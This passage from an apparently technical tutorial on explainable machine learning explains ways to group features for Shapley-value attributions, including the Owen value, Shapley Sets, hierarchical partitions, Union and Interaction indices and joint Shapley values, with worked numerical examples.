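Clustering can also separate the one-hot columns of a single feature. If there are 50 equally common car colours, knowing that a car isn't red barely changes the probability that it is blue, so the two columns are nearly independent and the algorithm may put them in different groups. An analyst should put such columns in one group before clustering the rest.

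In the workshop paper, Jullum and colleagues object that groups based on dependence have no practical meaning and are hard to learn from. That seems too strong for a group of twenty sensors that measure the same temperature, but it is fair for a group that combines, say, age, home value and the number of open loans.

### Grouping by interactions in the model

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, group features that interact. In their example, the model is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, and each feature is 1 in the explained input and 0 on average. Each feature's Shapley value is 1, which they find misleading because changing X₂ or X₃ to 0 lowers the output by 2, twice as much as changing X₁. Their method gives 1 to X₁ and 2 to the group of X₂ and X₃.

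To test whether two sets of features A and B interact, the algorithm calculates

|v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)|.

If the result is above a threshold, the sets interact. The algorithm first tests one feature against all the others together. If they interact, it divides the others in half and tests each half, continuing until it finds the individual features responsible. It groups these with the first feature, then tests the larger group against the remaining features. When no more features join, it starts a new group. For d features, the number of tests grows roughly as d log d.

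We can try this on the worked example without its last term, 10 + 2a + 4c + 6ab. Changing a, b and c together raises the output by 12, while changing a alone raises it by 2 and changing {b, c} raises it by 4. The difference is 12 − 2 − 4 = 6, so a interacts with at least one feature in {b, c}. Testing a with b gives 6 and testing a with c gives 0, so we group b with a. The group {a, b} doesn't interact with c, so the final groups are {a, b} and {c}.

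The model is now additive across the groups, so a group raises the output by the same amount no matter which groups have switched before it. Its value is therefore its effect when it switches first, which is 8 for {a, b} and 4 for {c}. We don't need to sum over sets of groups, so even with hundreds of groups, we need only one more output per group.

Additivity across the groups also makes these values equal to the sums of the features' values in the baseline game. Sivill and Flach's method therefore only determines which features should share one number.

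The first experiment on Shapley Sets used three artificial models with seven features. Shapley Sets had an average error of zero, while separate Shapley values had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. But the correct value for each feature was defined as the value of its whole group. For the model 2X₁X₂ with both features at 1, the correct value was 2 for each feature, so the Shapley values of 1 and 1 were wrong by definition. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm found the right groups, but it doesn't show that its values are more accurate than Shapley values.

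Sivill and Flach acknowledge two limitations of the method. First, the groups depend on the threshold, especially in the conditional game, where related features also count as interacting. Second, if the model isn't additive across any groups, all the features end up in one group. This happens in the full worked example, where the term 12abc connects all three features and that group's value is the entire gap of 24. Complex models may often have enough interactions to cause this.

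A single test can also miss an interaction. In the model ab − ac, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the two interactions cancel when the algorithm tests a against {b, c}. Testing other pairs of inputs would reduce this risk.

### Combining the criteria

I would first group columns that together encode one fact, because they should stay together whatever the question is. I would usually group the remaining features by meaning, since a group's value is of little use if nobody can say what the group represents.

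The other two criteria can then serve as checks. If two groups are strongly dependent, an analyst can merge them or compare the marginal and conditional values. If a group doesn't interact with any other group, its value in the baseline game doesn't depend on how the other features are grouped, so the choice of partition matters less.

### Images, text and time series

A photograph can have millions of pixels, and few people want a value for each one. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that the players can be whole images instead of pixels, or words instead of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads). An absent image or word is then completely hidden, which prevents hybrid inputs that contain half a word, much as grouping colour columns prevents a car with no colour. For a single picture, Jullum and colleagues suggest superpixels, small regions of neighbouring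 pixels that look alike.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) divides a time series both by variable and by time. It first groups variables that depend on each other, using a measure that also detects curved relationships. It then cuts each group's series where it detects a change in the group's distribution. Each player is one group of variables during one of these periods, and when a player is absent, the method replaces its values with each variable's average. For data from an electrical transformer, this grouping reduces 896 measurements to about 24 players.

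They compared their method with five others on four datasets, using the same type of neural network throughout. After spreading each player's value evenly over its measurements, they replaced the most important measurements with averages and recorded how much worse the predictions became. A higher score means that the explanation found measurements the model relied on more heavily. Scores are comparable only within a dataset:

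| Dataset | Variables × time steps | Kim and Park's method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 9 × 96 | 3.955 | 3.453 |
| Electrical transformer | 7 × 128 | 26.524 | 24.411 |
| Heart recordings | 12 × 1,000 | 0.171 | 0.132 |
| S&P 500 share index | 11 × 20 | 0.0000594 | 0.0000370 |

Kim and Park also tested the two kinds of grouping separately on the transformer data. The full method scored 25.86. The score fell to 23.25 when they replaced its time periods with the same number of fixed windows, and to 18.15 when they kept every variable separate. Grouping the variables mattered more than choosing where to divide the time series.

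In a further test on artificial data, their method recovered the relevant measurements 24.4% better than the best alternative. They point out that this test may favour their method, because they built the data from groups of variables over periods of time.

Their groups for the share index show how odd dependence-based groups can be. The day's opening, lowest and closing prices form one group, but the highest price is on its own. A financial analyst would almost certainly group all four.

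Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, found even less benefit from choosing the cuts carefully. They compared eight ways to divide a time series, using four types of classifier and five datasets, including hand movements, eye movements and the brightness of stars. Dividing the series into equal lengths usually worked as well as or better than the more complicated methods, and the number of segments mattered more than where the cuts were. The main exception was a neural network that classified stars, for which the best method depended on how they measured the quality of the explanations.

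Papadeas and colleagues also recommend dividing each segment's value by its length before ranking individual time points. Otherwise, every point in a long segment gets the segment's full value and may seem more important than it is. In their experiments, dividing by length improved the scores in most cases, especially when the segments had very different lengths.

The two studies used different tasks and scores, so they don't directly contradict each other. Equal windows seem a sensible default for a single series. With several related series, grouping the variables probably deserves more effort.

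## What other ways are there to value groups and divide value within them?

A loan applicant who learns that the debt group raised their risk score may want to know which debt was responsible. The group's value alone doesn't show this, but a rule called the Owen value divides that value among the group's features. There are also several ways to value a single set of features without grouping all the others.

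### Dividing a group's value among its features

Suppose feature i belongs to group j, which has g features. Its Owen value is

Owenᵢ = Σ Σ W(|A|, m) · W(|T|, g) · [v(I⁻¹(A) ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(I⁻¹(A) ∪ T)].

The first sum runs over every set A of other groups, and the second over every set T of other features in group j. Each term is therefore what feature i adds when all the features of the groups in A are present, along with the features in T.

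*Agents that Matter* (2026), which uses the rule to divide credit among AI agents that work together, describes it as an average over the order of the groups and the order of the players inside i's group. In other words, it uses the same orders as the group values, in which each group's features arrive consecutively. In the worked example, with the groups {a, b} and {c}, there are four:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
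|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| b, a, c | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| c, b, a | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The Owen values of a and b are 8 and 6, compared with 9 and 7 when there are no groups. Both fall by 1 because a and b now divide the group's half of the term 12abc, so each gets 3 of the 12 instead of 4.

He and colleagues give the general formula in terms of dividends:

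Owenᵢ = Σ D(Q) / (t(Q) · |Q ∩ Gⱼ|), summed over every set Q that contains i.

Each group gets the same share of a dividend as before, then divides it equally among its own features in Q.

Giménez and Puente explain the second of Owen's two stages as bargaining inside the group. Once {a, b} has its 14 from the group game, a and b play a smaller game to divide it. The worth of a subset in this smaller game is the value it would get against the other groups if the rest of its own group left. Without b, feature a raises the output by 2 whether it arrives before or after c, so {a} is worth 2. Without a, feature b changes nothing, so {b} is worth 0. Together they are worth 14. The Shapley values of the smaller game are

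for a: 1/2 · (2 − 0) + 1/2 · (14 − 0) = 8,

for b: 1/2 · (0 − 0) + 1/2 · (14 − 2) = 6.

The Owen values in a group always add up to the group value. They are the Shapley values of the smaller game, so by efficiency they add up to the worth of the whole group, which is the group value. A report can therefore show 14 for the group and let the reader expand it into 8 and 6.

Naudot and colleagues recommend the Owen value when several features belong to one channel of evidence, as in their fraud example. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses it to explain forecasts of electricity demand. The method treats demand over the past seven days as one group, on equal terms with the other inputs, and then divides the group's value among the seven days.

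### Equal features with unequal values

The Owen value satisfies only part of the symmetry property. Two features that add the same amount to every coalition are guaranteed equal values only if they are in the same group. For example, the term 12abc depends equally on all three features, but c gets 6 of it while a and b, which share a group, get 3 each.

An example from Giménez and Puente shows how large the effect can be. Seven parties have 50, 21, 20, 19, 13, 9 and 3 votes, and need 68 to pass a bill. The parties with 13 and 9 votes are interchangeable, because swapping them never changes whether a coalition wins. If the parties with 21, 20 and 13 votes form an alliance, it has 54 votes and a value of 1/3, of which the party with 13 votes gets 1/18. The party with 9 votes gets 0, because it can no longer turn a losing set of groups into a winning one.

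A reader shouldn't compare the Owen values of features in different groups as if they were ordinary Shapley values, since one feature may have a larger value only because its group is smaller.

### Groups that ignore each other

Aumann and Dreze's rule from 1974, now called the Aumann–Drèze value, also gives each feature a value based on its group, but it keeps all the other groups at their baseline values. The three rules divide the worked example as follows:

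| Rule | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, no groups | 9 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| Owen | 8 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Aumann–Drèze | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The Aumann–Drèze values explain only half the gap, but they could still be useful for a narrower question, such as how a customer's debts would affect the score of an otherwise typical applicant. They also take little computation, because a group of g features needs only 2ᵍ outputs. In the baseline game, all three rules give the same values if the model is additive across the groups, because there are no interactions between groups to divide or ignore.

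### Half-replaced groups return

Dividing a group's value among its features requires inputs in which only some of those features come from x. The Owen value therefore uses inputs that the group game avoids, but it splits only one group at a time. With 50 features in five groups of ten, computing exact Owen values for all the features needs 81,792 of the roughly 10¹⁵ hybrid inputs.

The effect is easy to see with the red and blue cars, where colour has a group value of 4. If the tree's outputs for green cars are again p for a high income and q for a low income, the Owen values are

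for the red column: (20 − p − q)/4,

for the blue column: (p + q − 4)/4.

With q = 0, each column gets 2 when p = 12, but red gets −4 and blue gets 8 when p = 36. The total is 4 in both cases, but the split depends on cars that neither customer has. An analyst should therefore leave one-hot columns undivided and use the Owen value only for features that are meaningful on their own.

The choice between the marginal and conditional games matters here too. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if the groups are independent, the Owen values in each group have the same total in both games. The individual values can still differ. In the earlier example of X₂ · X₃ with an unused copy X₁ of X₂, the group {1, 2} gets 3 in either game. The marginal Owen values are 0 for X₁ and 3 for X₂, while the conditional ones are 3/2 each. X₃ gets 3 in both games, so the copy's credit can come only from its own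 group.

### Groups within groups

Some features fall naturally into groups at several levels. A lender might separate finances from personal details, then divide finances into debts and savings, and debts into loans and credit cards. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the two steps of the Owen value to such trees, dividing each group's value among its subgroups until it reaches single features. Clustering the features by dependence can produce a tree, with each threshold giving one level.

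*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) derives, for images, a simple formula that applies when every group splits into exactly two parts. To find a feature's value, we follow the splits from the top of the tree down to the feature. At each split, the part without the feature is either entirely present or entirely absent, with equal weight. In the worked example, the first split separates {a, b} from c, and the second separates a from b. This gives four situations for a, in which it adds 2, 8, 2 and 20, so its value is the average, 8.

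The shape of the tree can strongly affect the values. Suppose the output rises by 8 only when a, b, c and d all come from x. Without groups, each feature gets 2. If the tree first separates d, then c, and finally a from b, then d gets 4, c gets 2, and a and b get 1 each. Someone who uses a binary tree only to save time may not expect this. Rashid and colleagues call the results an approximation of Shapley values, but more computation wouldn't remove this difference.

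After d levels of splits, there are 2ᵈ regions, each with 2ᵈ situations to consider, so the number of evaluations grows as 4ᵈ. Ten levels give 1,024 regions and need about a million evaluations, far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible coalitions but still far too many for most images. In practice, the algorithm starts with large regions and keeps splitting the one with the highest total value until it reaches a fixed number of model outputs. The pixels in an unsplit region share its value equally. However, a region containing strong positive and negative effects can have a total near zero, so the algorithm may never split it.

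The Partition Explainer in the SHAP package uses this approach with a tree of rectangles, cutting each one in half along its longer side. Rashid and colleagues instead build the tree from the image. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge neighbouring regions, preferring regions with similar colours and small areas. The splits then tend to follow the outlines of objects, so isolating an object takes fewer splits.

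Their method generally did better than SHAP's rectangles in seven experiments, which covered object recognition, faces and defects in hazelnuts. In one experiment, the model only reported the fraction of an object's pixels that were visible. Any tree gives the correct values for this model given enough time, so the advantage came from finding the object sooner. Twenty people also ranked explanations of a real image classifier by how helpful they were. They put the new method first in 51% of cases and SHAP's rectangles first in 6%. This is weaker evidence, because people may prefer explanations with clean outlines even if the model didn't rely on the outlined regions.

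### Estimating Owen values

Exact calculation becomes too slow when there are many groups or a group is large. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups, where even the group game has more than a billion coalitions.

One method estimates a feature's marginal Owen value by repeatedly sampling a set of other groups, a set of features from the same group, and one row of background data. For each draw, it measures how much the model's output changes when the feature switches from its value in that row to its value in x. The estimate is the average change over all draws. With 1,000 draws, this takes 2,000 model calls for one feature. Averaging every sampled coalition over 1,000 background rows would take two million calls, and the error would still shrink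 at the same rate.

As with group values, we can also sample whole orders by shuffling the groups and then the features inside each group. With 50 features, 1,000 such orders take about 50,000 model calls.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) follows Owen's two stages more literally. The players are events in a changing network, and each event has several features. For one event, the method draws l subsets of its features and replaces the remaining features with their averages. For each subset, it estimates the event's Shapley value from k random samples. It then uses Kernel SHAP to divide the event's value among its features. The amount of computation grows in proportion to k · l instead of exponentially.

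The name "Owen sampling" can be misleading here. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) point out in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that it usually refers to Owen's separate idea of writing the ordinary Shapley value as an integral. Their results label ordinary Shapley values "Exact Owen". An analyst who wants to divide group values should check that the software accepts a partition.

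### Valuing a single set of features

Sometimes an analyst is interested in only one set of features. For example, an auditor might want a single number for the five features that could reveal an applicant's ethnicity, and have no reason to group the other forty. Three values for such a set S measure different things.

The merge value, which Marichal and colleagues called the generalized Shapley value, is the method mentioned earlier in which only S is merged into one player. If S has s of the d features, its merge value is

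Σ W(|T|, d − s + 1) · [v(T ∪ S) − v(T)], summed over every set T of features outside S.

This value measures how much S contributes as a unit when every other feature acts separately. For {a, b} in the worked example, it is 1/2 · (18 − 10) + 1/2 · (34 − 14) = 14. It equals the group value only because the example has just one other feature.

The Interaction Index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, measures synergy, meaning how much more the features in S do together than separately. For a pair, it replaces the difference in brackets with

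v(T ∪ {a, b}) − v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T ∪ {b}) + v(T).

Without c, this is 18 − 12 − 10 + 10 = 6. With c, it is 34 − 16 − 14 + 14 = 18. The average is 12. For larger sets, the formula adds and subtracts the worths of all the subsets in the same alternating way. If a model only adds up its features, every set of two or more has an index of zero, however important the features are. The index is negative for features that duplicate each other, such as the two agencies' credit scores in the earlier example, whose index is −1.

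Kępczyński and Skibski propose the Union Shapley value, which measures the loss from removing S. To compute it, we remove the features in S one at a time and add up their Shapley values, recalculating after each removal. In the worked example, a has a Shapley value of 9, and b has no effect once a is gone, so the total is 9 + 0 = 9. If we remove b first, its Shapley value is 7. The remaining model is 10 + 2a + 4c, where a has a Shapley value of 2, so the total is again 7 + 2 = 9. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that the total is always the same, whatever order we remove the features in.

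With a single baseline, this procedure works with any software that computes ordinary Shapley values. The analyst notes the first feature's value, changes that feature in x to its baseline value, runs the software again, and continues until every feature in S has been removed.

The three values differ in how they count dividends. Suppose that a set Q has t features, of which q are in S. The merge value includes D(Q) / (t − q + 1) if Q contains any feature of S. The Interaction Index includes the same fraction, but only if Q contains all of S. The Union value includes D(Q) / t if Q contains any feature of S. For {a, b}, this gives:

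| Dividend | Summed value | Merge value | Interaction Index | Union value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}: 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {a, b}: 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| {a, b, c}: 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

Removing one member of Q is enough to destroy its dividend, so the Union value counts each lost dividend once, at the share a single feature would get. The summed value of 16 counts that share once for each member of Q that is in S. The difference of 7 is the overlap between a and b, which Kępczyński and Skibski call the Intersection Shapley value. For any pair of features, the Union and Intersection values add up to the sum of the two features' separate Shapley values.

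### The two pairs

Unlike summing and merging, the Union value can distinguish {A, B} from {A, C} in the earlier game, where A and B together make one unit of a good and C and D make another.

Each player has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A leaves, B can no longer make anything, so the Union value of {A, B} is 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. If A leaves, C can still work with D, so the Union value of {A, C} is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

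| | {A, B} | {A, C} |
|---|---|---|
| Summed value | 1 | 1 |
| Merge value | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction Index | 1 | 0 |
| Union value | 1/2 | 1 |

(One example in the paper prints 1/2 for {A, C}, but the formula and a later example both give 1.)

The Interaction Index distinguishes the pairs, but it gives {A, C} zero because A and C don't interact, even though losing them could still matter.

Kępczyński and Skibski object that merging changes the game and hides whether the players in the set depend on each other. For example, when players interact only in pairs, the merge value always equals the summed value, so it contains no extra information about the set.

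The objection matters most when someone has to choose a set. Suppose that features 1 and 2 together produce one unit, and features 3, 4 and 5 together produce another. An engineer can protect only two of the five sensors that supply these features, and wants to pick the pair that would be worst to lose. Merging and summing both give {1, 2} a value of 1 and {1, 3} a value of 5/6. The Union value ranks {1, 3} higher, at 5/6 compared with 1/2 for {1, 2}. This is the better ranking because losing sensors 1 and 3 stops the production of both units, while losing 1 and 2 stops only one.

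*Group Vitality Indices* applies the Union value to networks, where the aim may be to find the group of nodes whose loss would do the most damage. The paper proves that finding the best group is NP-hard under mild assumptions, so no known algorithm is fast for every large network. But computing the value of a given group is no harder than computing values for single nodes.

### Values that don't add up to the gap

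Merging does hide what happens inside a set, and group values have the same limitation. But if the aim is to divide an output gap, the group values of a partition have an important advantage, as the worked example shows:

| Method | {a, b} | {c} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group value | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Summed value | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Merge value | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Interaction Index | 12 | 8 | 20 |
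| Union value | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Like BGShapTree's results, the merge values fall short of the gap because each one comes from a game with different players. The Union value doesn't give the whole gap even to the set of all features, which gets 2 + 4 + 6/2 + 12/3 = 13. It is therefore better for comparing sets of the same size than for explaining how much of the output each set accounts for.

An analyst who wants a complete division but worries about hidden dependence can report group values along with an Interaction Index for selected pairs inside each group. In the two-pairs game, each group gets 1 whether the partition is {A, B} and {C, D} or {A, C} and {B, D}, but the Interaction Index inside each group is 1 in the first partition and 0 in the second.

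### Joint Shapley values

*Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) shows how to value many overlapping sets so that the results add up to the gap. Features arrive either alone or in sets of up to k, and every possible next arrival is equally likely. A set's joint Shapley value is the average amount it adds by arriving together. With k = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values.

With three features and k = 2, there are six possible first arrivals: three single features and three pairs. A particular arrival therefore has a probability of 1/6. If a single feature arrives first, there are three possibilities for the next arrival, namely either remaining feature or both together. The pair {a, b} can arrive first, with probability 1/6, or after c, with probability 1/6 · 1/3 = 1/18. Its joint value is

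1/6 · (18 − 10) + 1/18 · (34 − 14) = 22/9, or about 2.44.

The six joint values are:

| Set | Joint Shapley value |
|---|---|
| {a} | 6.44 |
| {b} | 5.33 |
| {c} | 5.56 |
| {a, b} | 2.44 |
| {a, c} | 2.33 |
| {b, c} | 1.89 |

These values add up to 24 before rounding. The value of {a, b} is much smaller than its merge value of 14 because the set now shares the gap with five others, including {a} and {b}. Therefore, 2.44 is not the total contribution of a and b.

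Harris and colleagues designed joint values to measure what a set adds, not how its members interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of a and b comes from x, and 0 otherwise. Switching both together doesn't change the output, so their joint value is 0, while their Interaction Index is −2. Harris and colleagues applied joint values to film reviews to compare single words with combinations, such as "disappointed" alone with the pair "won't" and "disappointed".

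The main drawback of joint values is their number. Fifty features have 1,275 joint values with k = 2 and 20,875 with k = 3, whereas a partition into five groups has only five values. Joint values also depend on k. In a vote among three equal parties where any two can win, a single party's value is 1/3 with k = 1, 1/9 with k = 2 and 2/21 with k = 3.
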